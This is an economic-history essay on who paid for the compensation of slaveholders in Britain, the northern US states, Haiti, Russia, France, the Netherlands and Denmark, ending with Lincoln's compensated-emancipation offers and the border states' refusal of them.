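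Most of those who received stock soon sold it. Agents commonly sold within a couple of days to jobbers, the dealers who made a market in bonds on the London Stock Exchange. In May 1836, the busiest month for Barbados, one jobber bought stock equal to 44 per cent of everything paid out from that colony's account. By 1844 only 36 of the 799 account holders who had collected compensation in stock still held any, £66,151 in total. Planters sold to raise working capital and settle debts, and agents sold to cover what they had advanced. Money lent in the Caribbean could also earn 5 to 8 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent on the stock.

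### Raising the twenty million

The government borrowed fifteen million pounds and paid the other five million in newly created stock. On 3 August 1835 the Treasury signed a loan contract with a group of City financiers led by Nathan Mayer Rothschild and Moses Montefiore. They agreed to pay the money in instalments in return for new government bonds. The historical record does not show how many of the bonds Rothschild and Montefiore kept rather than passed on to other investors. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, quotes Draper on this point in *This is what we know about the government loan* (2020).

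The government owed money to thousands of slaveholders while the lenders still owed money to the government, so Parliament let the National Debt Office issue claimants with certificates that paid daily interest. The certificates belonged to whoever held them, and the Bank had to accept them as money from anyone paying an instalment of the loan. A lender could therefore buy certificates from slaveholders and pay his instalments with them, without any cash passing through the government. Parliament capped the certificates at £13.5 million and made forging one a capital crime.

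The five million in stock went mainly to colonies that the government paid later. Barbados had not yet passed the local laws that ministers required before releasing any money, so in August 1835 Parliament set aside a separate account for its owners. The stock was 3.5% Reduced Annuities, an existing government bond with no fixed repayment date. Its market price on the day of the loan contract was £99 5s per £100. The Barbados owners were due £1,721,346, so Parliament created £1,734,354 of stock, which was worth the same amount in cash that day. A second account followed in 1836 for Mauritius, the Cape and the Virgin Islands. In late 1837, when the fifteen million was nearly used up, the government began paying any remaining owners in stock too, whatever their colony.

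Twenty million pounds was about 5 per cent of a year's national output and about 40 per cent of the government's spending in 1833, which Full Fact gives as £48.8 million. Anson and Bennett call it an unprecedented peacetime addition to the national debt, but the government did not have to find that much in any one year. Interest on the whole sum, at the rate Parliament set for the awards, came to about £677,000 a year, or 1.4 per cent of annual spending. Britain already owed roughly £800 million, much of it from the wars against France, so abolition added about 2.5 per cent to a debt that investors were used to holding.

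The payment's modern equivalent depends on the measure used. Full Fact puts it at about £2.4 billion adjusted for prices, about £17 billion adjusted for incomes, and over £100 billion adjusted for the growth of the economy. The first figure is the best guide to what the money could buy, and the last is the best guide to how much of the country's resources it took.

### Whether taxpayers were still paying in 2015

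In January 2018 someone asked the Treasury whether Britain had only recently finished paying for abolition. Officials replied, in HM Treasury's *Freedom of Information Act 2000* (2018), that the government had rolled the loan over into later borrowing, eventually including it in the 4% Consolidated Loan, an undated bond that the government could redeem from 1957 but never had to. The government redeemed the bond on 1 February 2015 while clearing the last undated bonds from its debt. The officials concluded that the money borrowed for abolition "was therefore fully repaid in 2015", and said repayment took so long because of the type of bond, not the amount.

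The government did finish repaying the debt in 2015, but nobody knows how much of the original loan was left by then. Between the 1830s and 1927, the government offered investors a choice of taking their money back or moving into a new bond. In 1927 it folded what remained into the 4% loan. The Treasury told Full Fact that it has no record of how many investors chose repayment, or of how much of the original loan was still outstanding in 1927. The National Archives says only that the government did not clear a "residue" of the slavery payments until 2015.

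British taxpayers paid interest until 2015 on a bond that had replaced some of the abolition debt along with other government borrowing. The abolition debt's share of that bond could have been anything from a few pounds to several million. Whatever its size, it was small in real terms by then, because the debt was fixed in pounds and prices had risen more than a hundredfold since 1833. Even if the whole £20 million had still been outstanding in 2015, repaying it would have cost less than 1 per cent of its original value after inflation.

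The 2015 payment is also poor evidence that taxpayers were still paying slaveholders' families. Owners who received cash mostly had it by the end of the 1830s, and being paid in cash gave them no government debt to hold. The lenders who had supplied the cash held the bonds, which could be traded daily on the Stock Exchange. Nearly all the owners who received stock, or their agents, had sold it by 1844. A descendant of a slaveholder might have owned some of the 4% loan in 2015, but only because someone had bought it, as any investor could.

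## Who bore the cost of paying slaveholders

British taxpayers supplied the twenty million pounds, but the slaveholders also received four years of unpaid labour from the freed people. They also kept a protected market for their sugar, which raised its price for everyone in Britain who bought it. Other governments divided the cost differently. Haitians paid their former colonisers out of taxes on coffee, and Russian peasants were still paying for their emancipation 45 years after it.

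### British taxpayers and sugar buyers

The government paid the interest on the abolition debt out of general revenue. Britain had no income tax between 1816 and 1842, and over two-thirds of that revenue came from customs and excise duties on goods such as tea, sugar, tobacco, spirits, malt and soap. A labouring family spent nearly everything it earned, much of it on taxed goods, so it paid a larger share of its income in duties than a landowner did.

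The amounts were small, though. The interest came to about £677,000 a year, or nearly sevenpence for each of the United Kingdom's some 24 million people. For a family of five that was 2s 10d, which a farm labourer on ten shillings a week earned in under two days.

Sugar buyers probably paid more than taxpayers did. The duty was 24 shillings per hundredweight on sugar from British colonies and 63 on foreign sugar, which kept almost all foreign sugar off the British market. The West India interest had lobbied for protective duties long before abolition, as Baker notes, but they did little to raise the price while the colonies grew more sugar than Britain consumed. Emancipation removed the surplus. Engerman (2012), in *Institutional change*, finds that average sugar output fell by 51 per cent in Jamaica and 43 per cent in British Guiana between 1824–33 and 1839–46. British buyers then had to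 compete for what the colonies still produced.

In 1840 colonial sugar sold for about 49 shillings a hundredweight before duty, roughly double the price of foreign sugar. Britain consumed about 3.6 million hundredweight that year, so if foreign sugar would have cost even 20 shillings less, buyers paid an extra £3.6 million, more than five times the annual interest on the abolition debt. But 1840 was an unusually bad year, and opening the market would have raised the foreign price. The extra money was not counted as compensation, and some of it went to workers and to growers outside the West Indies. Parliament began to remove the preference for colonial sugar in 1846 and finished in 1854. Even if the average yearly cost was a third of the 1840 figure, sugar buyers paid more than £10 million extra over the decade after 1836.

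### What the apprentices paid

From 1 August 1834 an apprentice owed the former owner up to 45 hours of work a week. The owner provided food, clothing, lodging and medicine, or gave the apprentice land and time to grow food. As in Stanley's first plan, apprentices could sell the rest of their time or buy their way out early, so some bought their freedom with cash while others worked until their terms ended. Domestic servants and other non-field workers were to go free in 1838 and field workers in 1840.

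Much of the conflict was about how to arrange the apprentices' 45-hour week. Five days of nine hours left Saturday free for a worker's own crops or for paid work. Many planters preferred eight-hour days, which extended the work into a sixth day. Some also stopped the customary allowances of salt fish, or took away the cooks and nurses who had served the field gangs, because the law did not require owners to provide them. Only the magistrates appointed from London could order punishment, and they sent many apprentices to the treadmill.

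An owner whose claim on a worker is about to expire has little reason to protect the worker's health, because he gets nothing from the worker's later years. In *The Economics of Emancipation*, Goldin (1973) takes the detailed rules and the officials Britain sent out to enforce them as evidence that Parliament foresaw this problem.

The economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman put a price on transitional labour in *Philanthropy at Bargain Prices* (1974). They start from the market price of a slave, which reflected all the surplus that buyers expected from him for the rest of his life, with later years counting for less. An owner who keeps a worker for six years and then loses him has kept today's price minus the present value of the price in six years:

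value of six years' labour = price now − (price in six years ÷ 1.1⁶)

Goldin uses the 10 per cent rate because it appears to have been the usual return on owning slaves. A man might be worth £60 now and £55 when he is six years older. At 10 per cent, that £55 is worth £31 today, so six years of his labour are worth £29, or 48 per cent of his price.

Fogel and Engerman concluded that the British owners got back close to the full market value of their slaves, about half in cash and half in labour. This estimate is too high. An apprentice owed 45 hours a week rather than the sixty or so that slaves had worked, which reduces the labour share from 48 to 36 per cent of the price. The term also ended two years early for field workers. If the man in the example would have been worth £57 after four years, three-quarters of his labour for that time was worth about £16, or 26 per cent of his price.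 Adding the cash, about 44 per cent, gives 70 per cent. Owners still had to feed and house a worker for the whole week, which lowers the total a little more.

Twenty-six per cent of the commissioners' £45.3 million valuation is nearly £12 million. The freed people therefore contributed more than a third of what the owners received in cash and labour together, and British taxpayers paid the rest.

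The apprenticeship ended early because it would have been very hard to run after the summer of 1838. Non-field workers were due to go free on 1 August that year, while field workers on the same estates, often their husbands, wives and children, would have had to stay two more years. Abolitionists in Britain had published accounts of floggings and treadmills, and Parliament had tightened its supervision that spring. The colonial assemblies gave way and freed everyone on 1 August. Owners received no more money for the two lost years, which were worth about a tenth of a field worker's price.

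Owners elsewhere also got less labour than the law had promised. Beauvois's *Compensation as a Driving Force for Abolition* compares the length of forced labour set by each abolition law with the time freed people actually served. Cuba's owners were promised eight years and got six. Denmark's were promised twelve and got one, because thousands of slaves on St Croix rebelled in July 1848 and the governor freed them immediately. Payment in labour was less secure than cash because it depended on people who did not want to work for their former owners.

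In some colonies, owners hardly needed the labour clause. Antigua's assembly skipped apprenticeship and freed its slaves outright in 1834, and the island's sugar output was nearly 9 per cent higher in 1839–46 than in the last decade of slavery. Engerman's figures suggest that scarce land was the reason. Antigua had about three square miles of land per thousand people, and Barbados, where output also rose, had fewer than two. Freed people there had nowhere to farm for themselves and mostly went on working for the planters, who could keep wages low. Owners in these islands therefore received compensation partly for losses they did not suffer.

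British Guiana had over 800 square miles per thousand people, and many freed workers left the estates to farm for themselves. Planters replaced them with indentured labourers, nearly 239,000 of whom came from India between 1838 and 1918. The colony used general taxes, including duties on imported food, to pay part of the cost of bringing these labourers over, so freed people helped pay for workers who competed with them for jobs.

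### What a free-womb law cost, and whom

The northern United States had far fewer slaves than the Caribbean. According to the economic historian Jenny Bourne, New York had just over 20,000 and New Jersey close to 12,000 around the time of the Revolution. Most northern states freed only the children of slaves, and only after long service. New York's law of 1799 kept boys in service until 28 and girls until 25.

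Goldin prices such a law with the same subtraction, using slave prices from Maryland. Suppose that a newborn boy is worth $30 and a man of 28 is worth $400. Under lifelong slavery, the owner of the child also owns the future man, but the law takes the man away:

owner's loss = $400 ÷ 1.1²⁸ ≈ $28

The boy's service until 28 is worth only about $2 on the day he is born, because rearing him costs money for years before he earns any. Fogel and Engerman found that girls began to earn more than their keep at about seven and a half, and boys a year later.

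Goldin credits Engerman with the idea that the legislators of New York and New Jersey chose the ages of freedom so that owners would roughly break even on raising the children. If the law had freed children much earlier, raising them would have cost owners more than they could expect back, and owners would have abandoned them. If it had freed them much later, owners would have profited at the children's expense. Freeing men at 28 also fits an estimate that owners recovered the cost of raising a slave from birth, with interest, when the slave was about 26. The prices behind these figures come from southern slave markets, so they apply to the North only approximately.

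The owner in the example loses $28 of a $30 asset, but newborns were a tiny part of slave wealth. Suppose he also owns the boy's parents, worth $700 together, and they have four children in all, one every two years. If half of the children would have died before reaching 28, each birth costs him about $14. The four losses have a combined present value of about $35, or 5 per cent of the value of the parents, whom he keeps for life.

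Most of the compensation came from the children's unpaid labour. A free boy bound to a craftsman usually finished at 21 and kept what he earned from then on. A boy under New York's law worked seven more years without pay, at an age when his labour was worth most, and his parents remained slaves. In Pennsylvania, owners argued that the children of bound servants should also be bound until 28. The state's Supreme Court did not rule until 1826 that these children were free, remarking that otherwise the servitude might last "to the end of the world".

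Taxpayers paid a little too. New Jersey's law of 1804 let an owner hand a child over to the local overseers of the poor after a year. The state then paid for the child's upkeep, and the money often went to the same owner.

An owner could also escape the loss by selling a child, or the child's parents, to a slave state, where the buyer would pay for a whole life of labour. Goldin cites an estimate that smuggling an able-bodied slave south brought a gain of £40 after costs. She also uses the census to estimate how many people owners freed, abandoned or smuggled away. New York had 20,343 slaves in 1800, and at a natural growth rate of 20 per cent a decade it should have had about 29,300 in 1820. The census counted 10,088, about 19,200 fewer. That gap is probably too high an estimate, because children born after the law took effect were legally free and the census takers may not have listed them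 as slaves. It also does not show how many people were sent south, where they lost everything the law had promised them.

### Haiti's indemnity

In July 1825 a French squadron arrived at Port-au-Prince with an ordinance from Charles X. France would recognise Haiti's independence if Haiti paid 150 million francs to the former colonists in five yearly instalments and halved its customs duties on French trade. President Jean-Pierre Boyer accepted. The Haitians had been free for a generation and had defeated a French army to stay free, so they were paying to end a threat of invasion and a diplomatic isolation that hurt their trade.

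The first instalment of 30 million francs was several times the government's yearly revenue. Haiti borrowed 30 million from bankers in Paris, who kept 6 million and handed over 24 million. It now owed both the colonists and the bankers, and soon stopped paying either. In 1838 France cut the remaining 120 million to 60 million, payable over thirty years. This brought the total indemnity to 90 million francs, which matches the £3.6 million that Beauvois gives for Haiti. In a 2022 series, New York Times reporters traced about 112 million francs in payments on the two debts, the last made in 1888.

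Most of the money came from taxes on coffee exports, which merchants passed on to the peasants who grew the coffee by paying them less for it. Boyer also brought in a Rural Code in 1826 that tied labourers to estates, partly to revive exports. The code largely failed because people with their own plots had no need to obey it.

The New York Times team estimated that Haiti would be at least $21 billion richer today if the money had stayed in the country. The team assumed that Haitians would have invested the money and that it would have grown at the same rate as the economy. Nineteenth-century Haitian governments spent heavily on the army, so some of the money would have gone there. The loss to the treasury is easier to establish, because for decades the state sent a large part of its revenue abroad and had little left for schools or roads.

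The colonists did not do especially well either. The French commission that shared out the money gave them about a tenth of what it estimated their property, including land, buildings and slaves, had been worth in 1789. The indemnity comes to less than £8 for each of the 465,400 slaves in Beauvois's table.

### Redemption payments in Russia

Unlike slaves, serfs were legally bound to the land and usually worked part of the week for themselves. Alexander II freed over twenty million privately owned serfs in 1861. He gave them their personal freedom without charge, at least officially, but made them buy the land they had been farming for themselves.

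Officials set the price by dividing a household's annual rent by 6 per cent, so a household that paid its lord nine roubles a year was charged 150 roubles. The state advanced 80 per cent of that, or 120 roubles, to the lord, mostly in bonds, and the peasants owed him the other 30 directly. They were then to pay the state 6 per cent of its advance every year for 49 years to cover interest, principal and administration. This household owed the state 7.20 roubles a year and would have paid about 353 roubles in all on a loan of 120.

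The formula based the price of land on the rent serfs had paid, which put part of the price of the serf into the price of the land. In the northern provinces, where the soil was poor, serfs paid their rent largely from wages as carters, weavers or builders, so the formula made peasants pay for their own earning power. Officials valued the land at 867 million roubles, but it was worth about 648 million at the market prices of the following decade. About three-quarters of the gap came from the northern provinces, where the official price was almost twice the market price, and the rest came from the fertile black-earth provinces.

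The government deducted the lords' mortgage debts from the sum before paying them. The government was short of money after the Crimean War and faced a banking crisis, so a settlement that paid lords in bonds and collected from peasants suited it. The village commune was jointly responsible for the payments, so villages were reluctant to let members leave. Arrears grew, and in the 1880s the government reduced the payments. After the revolution of 1905 it halved them for one year and cancelled them from January 1907. By then the peasants had paid about 1.5 billion roubles.

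*The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* (Markevich and Zhuravskaya, 2018) compares provinces that had had many serfs with those that had had few, before and after 1861. It finds that emancipation raised farm productivity, industrial output and the height of army recruits, a sign of better nutrition, but that the land settlement cancelled part of the gain in farm productivity. The estimate covers the whole settlement, including the commune's control of land, so the harm done by the payments cannot be separated out. Even so, peasants seem to have been better off free and in debt than as serfs.

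### The French and Dutch treasuries

In 1843 a French commission under the Duc de Broglie proposed dividing the cost between taxpayers and slaves. It valued a slave at 1,200 francs and suggested that owners recover half of this from ten more years of slavery and half from the treasury. Parliament did not act on the proposal. In 1848 a revolutionary government decreed freedom for all the slaves within weeks of taking power, but slaves in Martinique rose and won their freedom before the decree reached them.

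By the time the Assembly voted the money in April 1849, there was no unpaid labour left to offer. The owners received 6 million francs in cash and 5 per cent government bonds with a face value of 120 million. This came to roughly 500 francs, or £20, for each of about 248,000 freed people, somewhat over 40 per cent of Broglie's valuation. In the plantation colonies the rate ranged from about 425 francs in Martinique to 711 in Réunion, and owners in Senegal received much less. The state also held back an eighth of the bonds to set up colonial banks, and gave the owners shares in them. French taxpayers paid for all of this. The freed people were also burdened, because from the 1850s colonial governors used work passes and a head tax to push them back to the estates.

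The Dutch law of 1862 set compensation at 300 guilders for each slave in Suriname and 200 in Curaçao (about £25 and £17), whatever the person's age or skill. The total, about 12 million guilders, came from the Dutch treasury, but in the 1850s as much as a third of the treasury's revenue came from the East Indies. Peasants on Java had to grow coffee and sugar for the government, which bought the crops cheaply and sold them in Europe. The compensation can't be traced to a particular source of revenue, but without the Javanese surplus, Dutch taxpayers would have had to pay more or give up other spending.

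Freed people aged 15 to 60 in Suriname also had to work under contract for ten years. This let the planters as a group keep their workforce, but the workers earned wages and could choose their employer, so no single owner could count on keeping his own former slaves.

| Case | Money to owners | Money per slave | Forced labour promised | Forced labour served | Who supplied the money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
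| Britain | £20 million | £26 | 4–6 years | 4 years | British taxpayers |
| France | £5 million | £20 | None | None | French taxpayers |
| Netherlands | £1 million | £25 in Suriname, £17 in Curaçao | 10 years, waged, in Suriname | 10 years | Dutch treasury, with revenue from Java |
| Denmark | £0.2 million | About £10 | 12 years | 1 year | Danish taxpayers |
| Haiti | £3.6 million | £8, for land as well as slaves | None | None | Haitian peasants, through coffee taxes |

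### What decided who paid

Governments with good credit could afford to charge their own taxpayers. Britain and France spread the cost over decades by selling bonds or giving them to the owners. The Russian state also paid in bonds but could not carry the cost itself, so it made the peasants service the debt. Haiti could borrow only on terms that made its position worse.

Britain could also have borrowed the value of the apprentices' labour, so credit alone does not explain the pattern. Replacing the four years they served would have cost about £12 million at the commissioners' prices, with interest of around £400,000 a year, and ministers would have had to ask the Commons for that money. The apprentices' labour required no new tax or loan, and the apprentices had no vote. Neither did the peasants of Java, Russian villagers or the children of New York's slaves. Most of the British families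 who paid the sugar duties had no vote either, since only about one man in five could vote after 1832.

Freed people could sometimes refuse to bear the cost of compensation. The slaves of St Croix rebelled and cut their wait for freedom from twelve years to one, and the British apprentices, with help from abolitionists, cut their apprenticeship from six years to four. The timing helped those in the French colonies, because the Assembly settled the payment to owners after slavery had ended. Haitians had also freed themselves before any payment was settled, but France could still make them pay because it had a navy and could deny them recognition.

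If labour counts as compensation, Brazil's slaveholders also received some. They got no money at abolition in 1888, but for years they had been using the labour of children born under the law of 1871. Engerman therefore regards abolition in the United States in 1865 as the only major abolition of the nineteenth century that gave slaveholders neither money nor labour.

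## Why the United States never bought out its slaveholders

When slavery ended in the United States in 1865, owners lost nearly four million slaves, and only a few thousand of those owners ever received any payment. Abraham Lincoln had tried for much of the war to arrange compensation. Paying every owner would have been enormously expensive, and far more so per taxpayer than it had been in Britain. But Lincoln's offer also failed where the cost was small. Delaware had 1,798 slaves, and its politicians rejected a sum equal to nine hours of federal spending on the war.

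### What the slaves were worth

Goldin values the slaves of 1860 at $2.7 billion, or about $680 each. The economic historian Roger Ransom puts them at close to $3 billion, ten times their value in 1805. Planters had about as much capital in slaves as in all the South's farmland and farm buildings. Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The Economics of the Civil War* puts slaves at between 12 and 15 per cent of the country's real wealth.

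Income per head was $141 in 1860, so the country's 31 million people produced about $4.4 billion a year, and the slaves were worth about 60 per cent of that. The twenty million pounds Britain paid its slaveholders had been 5 per cent of a year's output. The federal government collected only about $56 million in 1860, nearly all from import duties, so buying every slave would have taken 48 years of its revenue.

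Buying out the slaveholders would have cost about $100 per white American, while Britain's buyout had cost about $4 per inhabitant of Britain. The American cost was higher partly because the United States had one slave for every seven white people, while Britain had one for every thirty of its own inhabitants. An American slave also cost about two and a half times as much as a slave in the British colonies, and Goldin's figure is based on the full market price, whereas Britain paid 44 per cent of market value.

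The cost of a buyout also kept growing. The slave population rose by about 22 per cent a decade, which at 1860 prices added about $54 million a year, nearly as much as the federal government collected. Slave prices rose by about 5 per cent a year during the 1850s, after inflation.

Earlier schemes had fallen far short of these sums. In 1825 Senator Rufus King of New York proposed that, once the government had paid off its debt, it should put the money from selling public land into a fund for freeing slaves and sending them abroad. The Senate did nothing. Elihu Burritt, a peace campaigner from Connecticut, also wanted to use the land money, and in August 1857 he held a convention of supporters in Cleveland. There the abolitionist minister John Rankin said that "freedom was more precious than money" (Noyalas 2025, *Book Review*). A financial panic began the same week, and the movement soon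 faded. Land sales brought in less than $2 million in 1860, enough to buy fewer than 3,000 slaves, while the slave population was growing by about 80,000 a year.

### How a national buyout would have worked

Goldin supposes that the government gives the owners thirty-year bonds paying 6 per cent, and pays off the bonds with a tax that is the same every year. The yearly cost follows from the usual formula for a loan:

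yearly payment = $2.7 billion × 0.06 ÷ (1 − 1/1.06³⁰) ≈ $196 million

Her own figure is $195.5 million a year, or $7.25 for each white person, which was about 5 per cent of average income. A white family of five would have paid about $36 a year for thirty years, more than a month's wages for a labourer earning a dollar a day. The British family of five had paid less than two days' wages a year. White southerners would have paid some of this tax, and if the government had refunded them, each white person outside the South would have owed $9.66 a year.

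Federal spending was about $63 million in 1860, so Goldin's plan would have roughly quadrupled it. Ransom writes that payments over 25 years would have tripled it, which is about right if the owners received no interest.

The plan's estimated cost depends on the slave prices used. Goldin's prices come from a sample of New Orleans bills of sale that Fogel and Engerman collected. Their prices for prime field hands are about 20 per cent lower than those an earlier historian had taken from the same records. Another estimate, which relied partly on the older prices, was about a billion dollars higher, which would have raised the yearly tax to nearly $10 per person.

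She also assumes that the government could buy every slave without driving up the price. Buying all of something normally raises its price, because the last sellers are the ones who value it most. But planters could hire the freed people, so labour would be no scarcer and the government would owe each owner only the market price. This holds only if freed people went on working as much as they had under slavery. After the war they worked about a third fewer hours, by one estimate, and if they had done the same after a buyout, planters' land would also have lost some of its value.

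Owners earned about 10 per cent a year on slaves, but Goldin thinks 6 per cent on bonds would have satisfied them, since a bond is much less risky. During the war, Congress considered bills that offered border states thirty-year bonds at 5 or 6 per cent.

A gradual plan would have been much cheaper. Goldin works out one on the model of the northern free-womb laws, in which children serve until they are 25 and the first of them go free in 1885. The effect of delay is easiest to see in a simpler case. Suppose that in 1860 the government had promised to end slavery in 1890 and to pay the market price then. Goldin assumes that the number of slaves would have grown by 22 per cent a decade and prices by 1.3 per cent a year, so the slaves of 1890 would have been worth about $7.2 billion. At the 10 per cent that owners earned on slaves, that comes to much less in 1860:

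owners' loss = $7.2 billion ÷ 1.1³⁰ ≈ $0.4 billion

The compensation would have covered 15 per cent of slave wealth. The slaves would have supplied the other 85 per cent by working for another thirty years, and many of the adults would have died before that time was up.

Most plans of the time included money for sending freed people out of the country, which supporters called colonisation. At $100 a person, a figure border-state congressmen used in 1862, this would have added $400 million to the cost of a national buyout.

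### Whether the war cost more

The war cost far more than $2.7 billion. Goldin and Lewis (1975), in *The Economic Cost of the American Civil War*, estimate its cost in two ways, both in 1860 dollars. The first adds up government spending, property destroyed by the armies and the lost earnings of dead and wounded soldiers, and gives $3.4 billion for the North and $3.3 billion for the South. The southern figure is partly guesswork. The Confederate army seized goods and often failed to pay its men, so its recorded spending per soldier was only about 40 per cent of the Union's. Goldin and Lewis instead assume that a southern soldier cost as much in wages as a northern one and half as much in equipment.

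The second method compares what people actually consumed after 1861 with what they would have consumed if income per head had kept growing at its pre-war rate. The North had caught up with that projected level by 1879, while the South was still below it in 1909. Discounted to 1861 at 6 per cent, the lost consumption comes to $4.3 billion for the North and $9.3 billion for the South, or over a thousand dollars for each southerner. These figures exclude the consumption of the soldiers who died.

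Goldin and Lewis estimate that no more than about $2 billion of the southern loss came from freed people choosing to work less. The freed people gained from that choice and would probably have made it after a buyout too. Even without that part of the loss, the South lost more than twice the value of its slaves. The North could have paid for every slave by itself and still been about $1.6 billion better off than it was after the war. The economist Gerald Gunderson, whose work Ransom summarises, found a smaller gap, putting both the cost of the war and the cost of a buyout between $2.5 billion and $3.7 billion.

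Nobody in 1860 could have known what a war would cost. In July 1861, after the fighting had started, Lincoln asked Congress for at least 400,000 men and $400 million. A buyout would have cost almost seven times that sum. Even if people had known that a war would cost the North $4.3 billion, a buyout would have saved the North money only if the chance of war without it was above 63 per cent.

Knowing the war's cost in advance would also have changed the bargain. Goldin notes that if everyone had known it, the South could have held out for much more than the slaves were worth. But the South might equally have had to accept less, because if it had foreseen losing three times the value of its slaves, it would have had every reason to avoid war on almost any terms. Nobody can say what the price would have been. A commentary on Econlib argues that we cannot know what either side would have accepted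 because nobody gave them the choice. That is true of the cotton states before the war, but Lincoln did offer the choice to the slave states that stayed in the Union, and their answers are on record.

### Lincoln's offers

Lincoln wanted emancipation to be gradual, voluntary and paid for, and he tried the idea in Delaware first. In November 1861 he drafted two bills for its legislature. Under both, the United States would have paid the state $719,200 in bonds, or $400 for each slave. The first would have ended slavery by 1867. Lincoln preferred the second, which spread the payments over 31 years. It would have freed newborn children and everyone over 35 at once, freed the others as they reached 35, and ended slavery completely in 1893. Delaware did not let owners sell slaves out of the state, which kept prices down, so $400 was probably a fair offer. Lincoln's friends in the state discussed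 the bill widely but met too much opposition to introduce it.

On 6 March 1862 Lincoln asked Congress for a resolution promising money to any state that began gradual emancipation, and Congress passed it. His main aim was to shorten the war. He believed the Confederates kept fighting partly because they expected Kentucky, Missouri and Maryland to join them eventually, and he thought they would lose this hope once those states gave up slavery.

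The New York Times and some members of Congress objected to the cost. In *Letter from Abraham Lincoln to James A. McDougal*, Lincoln answered one of them, a senator from California, by comparing the price with the cost of the war, which he put at $2 million a day. At $400 each, Delaware's 1,798 slaves would cost $719,200, less than half a day's spending. The 432,622 slaves in the four loyal slave states and the District of Columbia would cost $173 million, less than 87 days' spending. A state could set an end date for slavery, such as January 1882, and receive its money in twenty yearly instalments of 6 per cent bonds. The war lasted more than 1,100 days after he wrote the letter. But the purchase would have saved money only if emancipation in the border states had shortened the war by 87 days.

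The border-state congressmen said nothing for four days, so Lincoln invited them to the White House. Mr. Lincoln and Freedom's *Border States*, an online history, recounts that they claimed they had taken the offer as a threat to abolish slavery by force if they refused. Lincoln assured them that it was not. They asked him to publish the assurance, but he declined because he did not want to quarrel with Horace Greeley, the antislavery editor of the New York Tribune.

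Lincoln tried again on 12 July, this time warning them that if the war went on, slavery in their states would disappear "by mere friction and abrasion" and they would have nothing to show for it. Twenty of the 28 turned him down, according to Mr. Lincoln and Freedom's *Compensated Emancipation*.

In December 1862, a month before the Emancipation Proclamation took effect, Lincoln proposed a constitutional amendment to compensate states that abolished slavery before 1900. Each would receive federal bonds for every slave it had in 1860, at a price per slave that he left blank. A state that brought slavery back would have to return the money. Loyal owners would also be paid for slaves whom the war had already freed. The government would owe interest on the bonds only as states freed people, so most of the cost would fall on a later and larger population. Lincoln expected 103 million Americans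 by 1900, which would have cut each person's share to less than a third of what it was in 1862. The actual population was 76 million, which would still have cut it by more than half. Ratification required three-quarters of the states, which by Lincoln's count had to include seven slave states. Congress never voted on the amendment.

Lincoln's last offer followed a meeting with three Confederate envoys at Hampton Roads, off the Virginia coast, on 3 February 1865. One of them, Alexander Stephens, later recalled Lincoln mentioning $400 million as a sum that some northerners would support. Two days later Lincoln drafted a resolution to pay that much to sixteen slave states, in proportion to the number of slaves each had in 1860. Half would be due if the Confederates stopped fighting by 1 April, and the rest if the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, by 1 July. This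 came to about $100 a slave, 15 per cent of the 1860 price. Congress had already passed the amendment, so Lincoln was offering money for an early peace more than for the slaves. His cabinet opposed the plan unanimously, and he put the draft away.

| Offer | Slaves covered | Money per slave | End of slavery | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delaware bills, November 1861 | 1,798 | $400 | 1867 or 1893 | Supporters never introduced either one |
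| Letter to McDougall, March 1862 | 432,622 | $400 | For example, 1882 | Border states did not respond |
| Border-state bill, July 1862 | 1.2 million | $300 | When each state chose | Congress did not pass it |
| Constitutional amendment, December 1862 | Nearly 4 million | Left blank | Before 1900 | Congress did not vote on it |
| Draft after Hampton Roads, February 1865 | Nearly 4 million | About $100 | On ratifying the Thirteenth Amendment | Cabinet rejected it |

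### Why the border states refused

The twenty congressmen explained themselves in a long letter on 14 July 1862, beginning with the expense. Lincoln had addressed his resolution to every state, so they priced all four million slaves at $300 each, added $100 each for colonisation, and arrived at $1.6 billion. The same calculation for their own six states gave $478 million. Nearly two-thirds of the slaves counted in that second figure lived in Virginia and Tennessee, which had seceded and had only a few loyal members left in Congress. Lincoln's figure for the loyal states was $173 million. The Treasury was under strain in 1862, but it raised much more than this. The federal debt grew from about $65 million in 1860 to $2.7 billion in 1865, almost exactly the price that Goldin puts on the slaves, although wartime inflation makes the 1865 debt smaller in real terms than it looks.

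The border-state congressmen also doubted that Congress would ever pay. The March resolution promised money but set none aside, and the Senate had heavily rejected a Kentucky senator's motion to add $500,000 to it. The congressmen said their states would consider the plan carefully if Congress gave the president enough money to spend on emancipation. This doubt was their best argument, and Missouri's experience supports it. In the winter of 1862–63 the House approved $10 million for the state and the Senate approved up to $20 million, but the session ended before they could agree on a bill. Border-state members were partly to blame, though, since Missouri's own Democrats helped delay the bill in the House.

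The congressmen's next reason was that slavery was a matter for the states, and that nobody had the right to question a state's choice to keep it. Lincoln had accepted this from the start. His plan took effect only if a state passed its own law, which was how the northern states had already abolished slavery. The congressmen didn't hold to the point very firmly either, since they were willing to let their people consider the plan once the money was ready. The objection would have made more sense against pressure from Washington. Lincoln said there was no threat, but he had also told the congressmen that their states would lose their slaves anyway.

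Border-state congressmen denied that emancipation in their states would shorten the war. In their view, most southerners were fighting because they thought the government meant to take their slaves, so a federal emancipation plan would make them fight harder. The historian LaWanda Cox thinks this was a valid reply to Lincoln's main argument. No border state abolished slavery until late 1864, when the Confederacy was already close to defeat, so the war did not show who was right.

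Expected price rises are a weak explanation for owners' refusal to sell. Prices had gone up by more than half in ten years, which gave owners reason to keep their slaves, but the price of a slave in 1860 already reflected what buyers expected him to earn and to be worth later. Only owners who were more optimistic than the market would have refused the market price, although a national buyout would have had to deal with them too. The explanation is weaker still in the border states, where slaves were losing value by 1862. Kentucky's owners could only hope that prices would recover after the war. Lincoln understood this, and when Frank Blair, a Missouri congressman, suggested waiting for a military victory before pressing the offer, Lincoln answered that after a victory the owners might decide that the rebellion was finished and that they need do nothing.

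Kentucky's owners would have done well to accept $400 for each slave, which would have brought them $90 million for the state's 225,490 slaves. Early in 1865 the governor suggested ratifying the Thirteenth Amendment if Congress would pay about $34 million, by then the value of the slaves on the state's tax rolls, but the legislature rejected the amendment.

That left the question of how white people would live with free Black people, which money could do much less to settle. At the White House meeting in March, the congressmen had complained of the race problem they expected from a large free Black population. In their July letter, they assumed that freed people would leave the country and asked Congress to pay for their departure as well as for the slaves.

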